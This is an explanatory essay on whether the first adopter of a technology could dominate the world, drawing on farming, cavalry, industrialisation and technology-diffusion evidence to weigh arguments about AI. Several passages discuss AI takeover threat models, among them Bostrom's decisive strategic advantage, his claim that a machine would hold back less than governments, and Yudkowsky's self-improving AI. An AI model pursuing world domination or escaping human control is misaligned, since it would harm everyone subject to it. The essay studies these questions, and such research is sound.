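# Can one early adopter of a technology dominate the world? The evidence on leads, wealth and power

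## What a decisive advantage is, and how leads, wealth and capability are measured

Britain industrialised ahead of its neighbours, and for four years after the Second World War the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Both gained a great deal, but neither went on to rule the world. Economic and military historians have long studied parts of the question of whether the first actor to get a powerful technology could dominate all the rest. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up more recently, because some of them expect AI to give whoever develops it first an unusually large lead.

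A lead of that size is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom wrote that an actor has this advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. Bostrom had a race between AI projects in mind. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) explains that the outcome depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. Faster progress widens that gap, so a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader finishes. The definition would also cover a weapon, an industrial process or a way of organising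 an army if it gave its owner a large enough advantage.

How large an advantage must be to be decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Domination is also harder to achieve than destruction. The EA Forum adds that it may require that nobody can successfully attack the dominant actor, now or later. By that standard, a state that could ruin every other state but would be ruined in return would not dominate the world.

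### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom's definition concerns what an actor is able to do, so an actor can meet it without ever taking control. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" abbreviates Bostrom's term), a correction of his 2019 essay on AI, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that a faction with the advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try for control, or might try and fail through bad luck.

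The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the standard example. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, explains why a human government might hold back even with a fair chance of success. People dislike staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a tenth more. Governments and movements also have to worry about their own members, because a group with 60% support that shuts out the other 40% may then split itself. Bombing twenty Soviet cities would also have caused enormous losses, above all of life. Bostrom thought that these restraints would affect a machine much less.

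In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale argues that a decisive advantage requires a plausible political will to use it as well as the ability, because an advantage that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly deserves the name. On that definition, an engineered disease that spared only a chosen few might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The definition is sensible for predicting what a particular government will do, but ability and will are better kept apart when reading history. No state has ever ruled the whole world, perhaps because none was able to or perhaps because one was able and declined, and we can't tell which from outcomes alone.

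### Which actor, what kind of domination, and for how long

A firm needs a far bigger technological jump than a large state does. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion underneath, he wrote that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output by Forethought's figure, so it would need to triple its output to match everybody else combined, if theirs stayed the same. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half.

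In these calculations the actor has to outweigh the whole world, but one reader of Grace's summary doubted that this was necessary. Overpowering the right fraction of the world, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and a project that was good at stealing would not have to produce everything itself. Christiano replied that governments are more likely to confiscate the assets of a firm that has grown too strong than the firm is to steal from others. Kokotajlo worries instead that a small group could gain control of a larger one, as quite often happens. He imagines a company capturing the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand tactics, without ever fighting it. An actor's initial size is a poor guide to its prospects if that route is realistic. Otherwise, we can learn little about firms from evidence about states.

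A technology could also take over the world without its inventor doing so. Grace notes that the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because they would work for different owners. She regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies.

"Domination" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean the ability to win a war against any likely coalition. It can also mean economic weight, as when Forethought considers a country that comes to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Or it can mean ruling the world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory.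 An actor can achieve one of these without the others. A country with nearly all the world's output might still face neighbours with nuclear weapons, and a democratic world republic would be a singleton even if it formed without conquest.

Whether a lead looks decisive also depends on the period measured. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but over the longer period from 1945 to 1990 it was one of two superpowers. Bostrom thought that an actor with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up, and that a singleton, once formed, might last forever. That claim needs much stronger evidence than the claim that someone was once ahead.

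### Leads in time and leads in capability

A lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the two are easy to confuse. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in capability is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment.

Suppose that two economies follow the same path, one ten years behind the other. If both grow at a rate *g* per year, the leader's output is (1 + *g*)^10 times the follower's. That is about 1.2 times at 2% annual growth, roughly the pace of a rich country today, and about 6 times at 20%. The same ten-year lead therefore produces a much larger gap in output when growth is faster.

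An output gap can also be converted into a lead in time. A gap of 22% equals ten years of growth at 2%, but only about thirteen months of growth at 20%. So saying that one country is "two years ahead" in some technology, or "30% ahead", means little until we know how fast the technology is advancing.

Kokotajlo treated the two measures as one in his 2019 essay, and he retracted its main argument when he noticed the mistake. He illustrates the difference with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if the first car is three seconds ahead at the bottom of the ramp, it is still three seconds ahead at the top.

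When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Forethought observes that if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. The ratio rises only if the leader grows at a higher percentage rate, and a large part of the dispute is over whether being ahead tends to cause that.

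These examples use output only as a stand-in for capability. A side with six times its opponent's output may be certain to win if the opponent has rifles, but unable to win if the opponent has a secure nuclear arsenal.

### Wealth and capability

An actor's power depends on its wealth, meaning the output, tax revenue, people and equipment it commands, and on how much it can achieve with a given amount of wealth. As a first approximation, power is the product of the two.

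The political scientist Michael Beckley has turned this into a measure. In *The power of nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that common indicators of power, such as total output (GDP) and military spending, exaggerate the strength of poor and populous countries because they ignore what a state must spend to police, protect and serve its own people. He argues that power depends on the resources left over. Calculating these for every country is laborious, so he approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. GDP per person stands for efficiency, including military efficiency, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book on American power.

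The index is *Y* × (*Y*/*N*), where *Y* is output and *N* is population. A country with ten times its rival's population and a quarter of the rival's output per person has an economy two and a half times as large, but its score is only about 0.6 of the rival's (2.5 × 0.25). Beckley's historical example, which InDepthNews' *The secret of greatness lies in net resources* retells, is the war between China and Japan that began in 1937. China had far more people, a sizeable economy and a big army, but Japan used what it had much more efficiently and came out ahead in net resources.

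The index makes it hard to separate wealth from capability, because output per person is itself a kind of wealth. It also does not capture an army's ability to fight well for reasons unrelated to income. Beckley would argue that this omission matters little. In a statistical article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, he found that economically developed states field more effective forces, and concluded that military power seems to come from the economy rather than from political institutions, culture or education.

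*Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (2000), a handbook for analysts from the American research organisation RAND, separates more of the steps from resources to military power. It lists national resources, including technology, skilled people and capital, then how well a country mobilises them, and then military capability, which includes "conversion capability", the skill of turning resources into effective forces. Two states with equal incomes could differ greatly in that skill.

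A new technology can change either factor. Steam engines in mills raised output, and a government could tax the extra output and spend the money on anything, including ships. Quinine, a drug against malaria, did little for European output but kept European soldiers alive in places where they had previously died. In *Tools of Empire*, which OpenAI cites in a paper on AI and international security, the historian Daniel Headrick shows how quinine and steamships extended Europe's military reach.

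Who can benefit from a technology depends on which factor it changes. An advantage that works through wealth favours actors that are already large, and usually takes decades to build up. An advantage in how well an actor uses its resources may let a small force defeat a much richer one, possibly before the richer one understands what is happening.

### Do leads erode or compound?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on competition in advanced AI, describes two opposite expectations that informed people hold about what happens after someone gets ahead. One is that leads erode. Rivals invest, imitate and move their resources into the new field, so the only real uncertainty is how quickly they catch up. Christiano's note in Grace's summary explains why even the leader tends to help them. A technology is worth more the more widely people use it, so a small group with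 an invention normally does best by selling or leasing it. In wartime an inventor has more reason for secrecy, but it also needs its allies' strength, and Christiano expects the sharing to continue until at most a handful of competing coalitions remain. A small group that keeps everything to itself will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage makes up for its size.

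The other expectation is that leads compound. Better technology is used more widely, its makers learn from that use how to improve it, and the profits pay for equipment that rivals cannot afford. Kokotajlo adds that a known leader attracts talent and investment more easily, and that big companies often lobby for rules that slow their competitors down. Sytsma calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" when such feedback keeps widening it until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Like Bostrom, he means the capacity to dominate, whatever the leader intends to do with it.

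Copying can narrow a gap at the same time as the benefits of being ahead widen it, and a modest difference between the two rates decides whether the gap shrinks or grows. If copying removes 10% of the gap each year and the benefits of being ahead add 5%, the gap halves in about fourteen years. If the rates are swapped, it doubles in about the same time.

Several kinds of evidence bear on which process is stronger. Comparisons of whole eras, such as the arrival of farming or of industry, capture the largest gains ever made from being early, but there have been very few such eras. Statistics on how technologies spread cover many inventions and countries, though mostly inventions that their owners were willing to sell. Records of past wars show how often the richer side won, but they include few wars in which only one side had a revolutionary weapon. Case histories, such as the Spanish conquests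 in the Americas, show in detail how a small force can beat a large state, but historians remember them because they are unusual. Formal models can follow a feedback loop further than any country has yet gone, and their results depend heavily on the inputs. For AI, researchers can measure the gaps between today's developers, though only over a few years so far. Strategists can also consider what rivals would do to stop a leader from pulling away, which growth rates don't measure.

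## What early adopters gained from farming, cavalry and industry

Farming and industry changed the way people live more than any single weapon has, so the groups that adopted them first had some of the largest head starts on record. In *Outside View of Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) used these cases to judge how much an early start is worth. He argued that early adopters gained every time, but less with each new transition. If the pattern holds, the next transition will bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He calls this an outside view, a psychologists' term for a forecast that relies on similar past cases and ignores the details of the case at hand.

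Hanson's cases are growth transitions, rare shifts to much faster growth. He gives their speeds in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article from the same year. The number of human foragers rose from roughly 10,000 to 4 million over about two million years, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and industrial output doubles about every 15. Hanson leaves out writing and computers because neither changed the basic growth rate. He places the slow growth of animal brains before the foragers, though he admits that cases so far back are very speculative.

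His estimates of what the pioneers gained come from Hanson (2008), in *History of Transition Inequality*. The first humans gained almost everything, since at most a few thousand individuals at some point gave rise to everybody now alive, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Farmers who moved into new regions contributed only 20–50% of the later population. Western Europeans made up about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubts that more than half of the people alive today descend from them. He concludes that starting the industrial revolution multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5. (Half divided by 18% is closer to 2.8, but the argument does not depend on the difference.)

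One of Hanson's three reasons for the decline is that fewer generations now pass while the economy doubles. He supposes that rivals find similar innovations after a fixed fraction of a doubling time, and that the pioneers can outbreed them until then. If a generation lasts 25 years, a doubling took 10,000 generations among foragers, 36 among farmers and less than one in the industrial era. Industrial pioneers therefore had almost no time to multiply before others caught up.

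Another reason is that people have become better at sharing information. When groups cannot learn from each other, a discovery spreads only as the discoverers' descendants displace everyone else, but neighbours who can learn of it adopt it and survive. Hanson also argues that groups find it harder to displace others they depend on. In his account, Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, because the region industrialised as a unit. Western Europe did gain a good deal on outsiders. As larger regions come to depend on each other, a small group has less chance of getting far ahead of the rest.

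Hanson thinks the trends in sharing and interdependence are fairly robust, but warns that the argument about generations is sensitive to how long a generation lasts. That is a serious weakness if the next transition involves software. He expects an economy of machine workers to double every week to every month. A one-month doubling would contain about thirty generations if copying a machine worker takes a day, nearly as many as in the farming era, and about 700 if it takes an hour. By Hanson's reasoning, this part of the early adopter's advantage could then grow again.

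### Farmers and foragers in Europe

For most of Europe, ancient DNA has since made it hard to maintain Hanson's claim that local foragers learned to farm fast enough to survive. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) used genetic data from 618 people who lived in Europe between about 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Europeans of the farming era owed more than 75% of their ancestry to incoming farmers, whose forebears came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. A 2026 paper, *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, estimates their ancestry at about 80% farmer and 20% forager.

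LaPolice and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often foragers took up farming, because DNA cannot show this directly. Simulated individuals moved across a map of Europe, had children, competed for food and sometimes learned to farm from people nearby. The researchers varied the rate of learning until the simulated ancestry matched that of the real samples. The best fit was about 0.1% a year, so only one farmer in a thousand at the edge of the expansion converted a forager each year. Adding mountain barriers, or faster travel along the Danube, the Rhine and the Mediterranean coast, barely changed the estimate. Farming advanced by about one kilometre a year, and learning accounted for only about 0.5% of that speed.

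Europe's foragers therefore fared much worse than Hanson thought. His sequence still declines, from nearly complete displacement by early humans to 75–80% by farmers and a smaller share for industrial Europe, but the drop at farming is slight. This also weakens the link he draws between open information and equal outcomes. Foragers could see the farmers' fields and animals, yet few took up farming, apparently because it meant giving up their entire way of life.

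Farmers may have displaced foragers without violence. LaPolice and colleagues begin one version of their model with foragers at a twentieth of the farmers' density, and at those numbers farmers could come to dominate just by having more surviving children on the same land.

Slightly more copying would have greatly changed the outcome. In the simulations, once the learning rate passes about 0.3% a year, farmer ancestry falls below half across most of the map. Migrating farmers still drive almost all of the expansion at that rate, but converts raise children who farm too, so even a few converts leave many descendants. A small difference in how readily neighbours learn can therefore determine whether an early adopter replaces them or merges with them.

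The outcome also varied from place to place. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* reports that local foragers in central Anatolia appear to have taken up farming themselves. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* describes repeated mixing between farmers and foragers on the lower Danube, but notes that in the Baltic region the change was gradual and brought little or no farmer ancestry. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* provides evidence that foragers with no farmer ancestry still lived in north-central Poland around 4300 BCE.

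Several genetically distinct groups in the Fertile Crescent began farming independently. Their successors spread across Europe at one kilometre a year, taking some three thousand years to cross it. Farmers as a population came to dominate the continent, but no single village or chief ever ruled it.

### Iron and cavalry

Iron weapons and mounted warfare are not on Hanson's list because neither produced a new growth rate, but they are more relevant to military dominance. Historians also have enough records to compare many societies that had them with many that did not. The largest such comparison is *Rise of the war machines* (2021), by Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues. They used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to follow 35 regions through 373 states, chiefdoms and other independent communities, from the first farmers to just before industrialisation. For each century they recorded which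 of 46 military technologies a region used, from metals and armour to fortifications, and combined the answers into one score. They then looked for conditions in one century that predicted the score in the next.

Having iron and cavalry was one of the strongest predictors that a region would adopt other military technologies. Turchin and colleagues think that both gave such an advantage that neighbours had to respond. Riders from the Eurasian steppe, armed with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows, threatened the farming states to their south. Over many centuries, those states took up riding and developed better armour, crossbows and walls. A larger world population and a location near the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia, also predicted greater adoption of military technology.

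A state's population, territory and sophistication of government had no detectable effect on its later military technology. Big states had more people and revenue to devote to weapons, but over the centuries this did not keep them technologically ahead of small states in the same network. The lead passed from region to region, mostly along a belt south of the steppe, and latecomers such as Sogdiana, in today's Uzbekistan, gained technologies faster until they caught up. In the regression, regions with high scores also tended to add less in the following century. Part of that slowdown may reflect the scoring, since a region that already has most of the 46 technologies has few left to gain.

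A region's score rises in the same way whether its people copied a technology or a conqueror brought it, so some of what looks like catching up may be the result of conquest. This is the evidence's main weakness on the question of domination, and Turchin and colleagues say that future work must separate the two. The data are also recorded at hundred-year intervals, so a state could have gained a decisive lead and lost it again without either change appearing. There has also been little independent checking. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found that six of the eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved used Seshat.

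New weapons seem to have helped build large states. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible explanations for the rise of bigger and more elaborately organised societies, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best combination was more productive farming and military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. This supports the idea that a military technology can enlarge the states that use it, but it does not show that the first users gained most.

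Some late adopters became powerful. Arabia had only small-scale societies when it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, and a few centuries later it became the centre of an empire. The Comanche had horses only because Spanish colonists had brought them across the Atlantic, yet they built what Big Think describes as an empire on the Great Plains of North America. In both cases, how each society used the technology seems to have mattered more than who had it first.

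### Britain and the other industrial countries

Industry is a better test of a single country's lead, because historians broadly agree on which country industrialized first and can quantify what followed. The percentages below are the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of shares of world manufacturing, taken from *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, part of a Macmillan history textbook.

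| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Europe as a whole | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold in 130 years, but even in 1880 it was less than a quarter. By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain. In 1913 Britain had 14.0% of world industrial production and Germany had 17.7%, according to figures from Fordham University, which do not exactly match Bairoch's.

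Britain's share of the world's total output, which includes farming and services, changed less. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it was about 5% in 1820, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913. Over the same period, the United States' share rose from about 2% to 19%, and that of Western Europe as a whole rose from under a quarter to a third.

These numbers only partly support Hanson's remark that Britain did not gain much on its neighbours. Britain's share of Europe's manufacturing rose from 8% in 1750 to 37% in 1860, and was still 37% in 1880. Britain mined about fifteen times as much coal as Germany in the early 1820s, but only about one and a half times as much by the early 1900s. Hanson's remark fits the eventual outcome but not the decades before it, and a country with a fifteenfold advantage might do a great deal before its rivals catch up.

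Bairoch also estimated industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. In Macmillan's table of these estimates, every country listed was between 4 and 10 in 1750, so China's and India's large shares of world manufacturing then reflected their huge populations. By 1860 Britain had reached 64, against 21 for the United States and 15 for Germany. By 1913 the United States had passed Britain, by 126 to 115, and Germany had reached 85.

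The same figures can be used to measure Britain's lead in years. Germany stood at 25 in 1880, the same level as Britain in 1830, so it was fifty years behind. In 1913 it was roughly where Britain had been in 1880, a little over thirty years behind. British industrial output per person kept rising between 1880 and 1913, but by less than 1% a year, compared with nearly 4% in Germany and the United States. Britain's lead therefore did not compound, since that would have required it to keep growing faster than its followers.

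Countries outside this group fell far behind. Between 1750 and 1913, industry per person fell from 8 to 3 on the same scale in China and from 7 to 2 in India. Britain's level rose from about 1.4 times India's to nearly 60 times. Europe and the United States together increased their share of world manufacturing from 23% to 86% by 1900.

By 1913, European states also ruled much of the world. The British Empire alone contained nearly a quarter of the world's people, most of them in India, and European powers had divided up almost all of Africa. Industry explains only part of this expansion. Spain and Portugal conquered their American empires long before industrialization, and Britain began taking control of Bengal in 1757, when Britain made only about 2% of the world's manufactures. Industrial strength made later expansion easier, including Britain's defeat of China in the first Opium War, but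 it never gave Britain control over France, Germany or the United States.

Whether an early adopter of industry dominated therefore depends on whether we count a business, a country or a group of countries as the adopter. No mill owner or engine maker came close to ruling even Britain. Britain itself was far ahead of every other country for a few decades in the middle of the nineteenth century. The industrial countries as a group kept a huge lead over the rest for more than a century, though they were at war with each other for part of that time. Their lead has since narrowed enough for China to become the world's largest manufacturer. A company that leads in some future technology might be in the position of a Lancashire mill, of Britain, or of industrial Europe, and we can't tell which from the history alone.

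### Can so few cases predict the next one?

Hanson's series has three or four transitions, depending on how many early ones count, and he accepts that this is thin evidence. In the magazine article he writes that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns we can see. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book of his earlier debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he gives a 25–50% chance that the next change in growth will break with the series.

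Hanson uses different measures for different transitions, a problem he did not resolve. For the first many-celled organisms he considers their share of the metabolism of all life on Earth, for farming the ancestry of later populations, and for industry the number of descendants. Descendants are a poor guide to industrial power. By Hanson's own figures, Western Europe's share of the world's population fell from 18% in 1500 to about 4%, over a period in which it grew rich and conquered other continents. He acknowledges that the gain in output was larger. One reader replied to *History of Transition Inequality* that the inequality that matters is in power, not in genetic success. On that measure, it is far from clear that industry gave its pioneers less than farming did, because no early farming village in Europe could have ruled a distant country as Britain ruled India.

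The choice of cases matters just as much. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard for judging self-improving AI. He preferred to compare such AI with the first living things that could copy themselves, or with the human brain, both of which took over completely. He complained that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and AI comes close to assuming the conclusion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he adds that everyone who forecasts from past cases picks a different set. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the steady improvement of computer chips, while one online critic grouped the whole idea with beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which has yet come true.

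Hanson answered that his list was not arbitrary, because he had picked transitions by the standards of research on economic growth, where thousands of researchers have tested the concepts over decades. He thought that anyone can invent a new way of dividing up history, and that we should trust one only after it has proved useful on cases we know well. This is a fair defence of looking at growth rates, but it is less convincing as a defence of his claim about who gains, because studying growth rates does not by itself explain how the gains are shared.

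Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a trend can break when its cause changes. He borrows it from the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that a trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the American central bank tried to exploit it. In Yudkowsky's own example, human engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and the total would never exceed 36 months. He does not believe the exact figures, only that progress would speed up. Human brains of roughly constant design did all the work in every transition since farming, so the record contains no case in which the inventors themselves improved.

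*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later essay, makes another argument against the outside view. The method earned its reputation by correcting people's known tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. That success is a reason to correct for this bias, but it doesn't show that extending historical trends works in general.

These arguments are strong against Hanson's forecasts of how fast the next economy will grow, but weaker against his claim about inequality. Faster progress makes a given lead in time worth more, as the example of two economies ten years apart showed, but it doesn't follow that one project will keep the progress to itself. For that, Yudkowsky must also assume that an AI can use its gains to improve itself faster than rivals can learn from it. Hanson thought the chance of a single AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful was below 1%,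 and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson's view was similar in *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023), where he gave a closely related scenario a chance of "much less than one percent".

A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* raised what may be the most practical objection. Rivals can usually work out how a farm or factory operates, but a company can keep a program's code on its own server, where outsiders will find it extremely hard to reconstruct. In the debate, Hanson attributes early adopters' smaller gains from farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily. If he is right, a technology that leaks less could reverse the trend toward smaller gains.

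An example Hanson used later in 2008 offers a partial reply. In 1962, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become remarkably productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation is that good tools depend on thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a team that keeps its tools secret gives up most of that help. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never helped enough in making better ones, whereas he expects a self-improving AI's gains to feed back strongly into its own improvement.

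## How fast new technologies reach rivals

Hanson's argument against lasting leads depends on rivals learning about a technology before its pioneers can get far ahead with it. Economists have measured how long dozens of inventions, from steamships to the internet, took to spread. New technologies now reach other countries and firms much sooner than they did two centuries ago, but poorer countries make less use of them once they arrive.

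### From invention to adoption

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the best-known measurements, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, a delay economists call the adoption lag.

Records rarely show when a country began to use a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. They explain in their 2008 draft that growth is fast at first and then slows, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. In simplified form, the logarithm of use in year *t* is *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*), plus terms for national income, where *T* is the year of adoption. The term *c* ln(*t* − *T*) adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to the growth rate, which is *c*/10 ten years after adoption and *c*/50 after fifty.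 They estimated *b* and *c* from American data, assumed both were the same everywhere, and found the *T* that best fitted each country's data.

For steam and motor ships, the estimated dates of typical use were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan had its first steamships decades before 1901. The fitted curve also matches Japan's data badly, because the Second World War destroyed almost its entire merchant fleet. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, about two-thirds produced a plausible and precise date. Most of the others gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented.

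The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in other countries has fallen steadily. In the draft, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or post-war globalisation. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

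A country's adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in that country. Even the leader has a lag, which was 25 years for American steamships. One country's lead over another is the difference between their lags. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares Western countries, a group that in its data includes Japan, with the rest of the world, using 25 technologies and 139 countries. Its trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach the others, a difference of 42 years. For a technology invented in 1983, the paper's date for the internet, the difference is about three years.

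Some followers closed the gap completely. In the 2008 draft, Japan's lag for steamships resembles Latin America's, but its lags for later nineteenth-century inventions match those of other rich countries. It adopted twentieth-century inventions faster than most of them. Japanese income per person rose from 42% of the rich-country average in 1870 to 26% above it in 1980. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore made a similar change after 1950. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended mainly on a country's education and skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it already had the preceding technologies. A leading country can restrict trade with a rival but has little influence over the rival's education.

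### Having a technology and using it widely

A country can have tractors without having many of them, so Comin and Mestieri also estimated how intensively each country used a technology compared with Western countries, after allowing for the country's income and for when the technology arrived. The average was 47% of the Western level. Outside the West, intensity was also lower for newer technologies, falling by about 0.5% for each later year of invention. By their trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones did, and one invented in 1983 about 24% as intensively.

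Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in their use of a typical technology shrink by about 4% a year, fast enough to halve a gap in 17 years. The differences shrink three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This and the previous finding can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Poor countries catch up in their use of tractors as tractors get older, but newer inventions tend to leave a wider gap in the long run.

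Differences in how intensively countries use technologies could account for much of the income inequality between them. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, a 3.9-fold increase in the ratio. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model of economic growth, the ratio grew 2.95-fold, about 75% of the actual increase. In the model, later arrival of technologies explained half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained the divergence in the twentieth. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in the model would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

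The match with the history of incomes is fairly impressive, because the estimates of lags and intensity did not guarantee it. But the exercise assumes that 25 technologies can represent all of them, and it does not explain why poor countries use technologies less. Poverty and low use may have common causes, such as bad roads, scarce credit or interest groups that block new methods. The economic historian Gregory Clark had already argued in 1987 that the key difference between nineteenth-century cotton mills in India and Massachusetts, which both had spindles, was how intensively they used them.

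A 2026 study for the World Intellectual Property Organization gives some hope that the gap in use is now closing, but the evidence is thin. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). For technologies invented before 1990, they too found that newer ones had wider gaps in use. Only three technologies in the data were invented later, all of them mobile networks. For these, intensity of use in developing countries rose by about 1.2% for each later year of invention.

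That result depends on counting the people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. The method also produced usable estimates for only 98 of the 251 combinations of country and mobile network. But for older digital technologies, where the data count actual users or devices, the average country's intensity is about 43% of the rich-country level for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers.

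The evidence of catching up is somewhat better for incomes. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) found that poorer economies have grown faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. Fink and colleagues, who cite this work, note that the change began at about the same time as the spread of digital networks, but they do not claim that one caused the other.

People abroad began using generative AI quickly. The United States produced more than 70% of global traffic to such services at launch, about 25% a month later and eventually about 20%. Foreign users could query a model, but its maker still controlled it. Older statistics on the spread of technology have the same limitation, since they treat a country that imports all its aircraft the same as one that builds them. By these measures, a technology can spread across the world while very few countries know how to make it.

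### Regional leads since 1500

Technology gaps between whole regions have sometimes lasted for centuries. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded which of 24 technologies people were using in 1500, before European colonisation, in the territories of 113 modern countries. The list included iron, the wheel, muskets, printing and ocean-going ships. They gave each territory a score from 0 to 1, weighting farming, transport, communications, industry and war equally.

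A territory's technology score in 1500 explains 18% of the variation in income per person in 2002. The figure rises to 50% when each country is given the scores of the places its present population came from. Much of the difference comes from the United States, Canada and Australia, where territories had some of the lowest scores in 1500 but most people now descend from Europeans, who had high ones. Western Europe's ancestry-based score was 0.92 and sub-Saharan Africa's was 0.30. A difference of that size is associated with a 7.6-fold gap in income per person, compared with an actual gap of 13.3-fold.

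Comin, Easterly and Gong found that a country ahead in one sector, such as transport, tended to stay ahead in that sector, even after they controlled for everything that affected the whole country at a given time. This fits their explanation that old technologies make new ones cheaper to adopt, as steam engines and iron rails did for the railway. They do not claim that old technology caused modern wealth, because some lasting advantage could have produced both.

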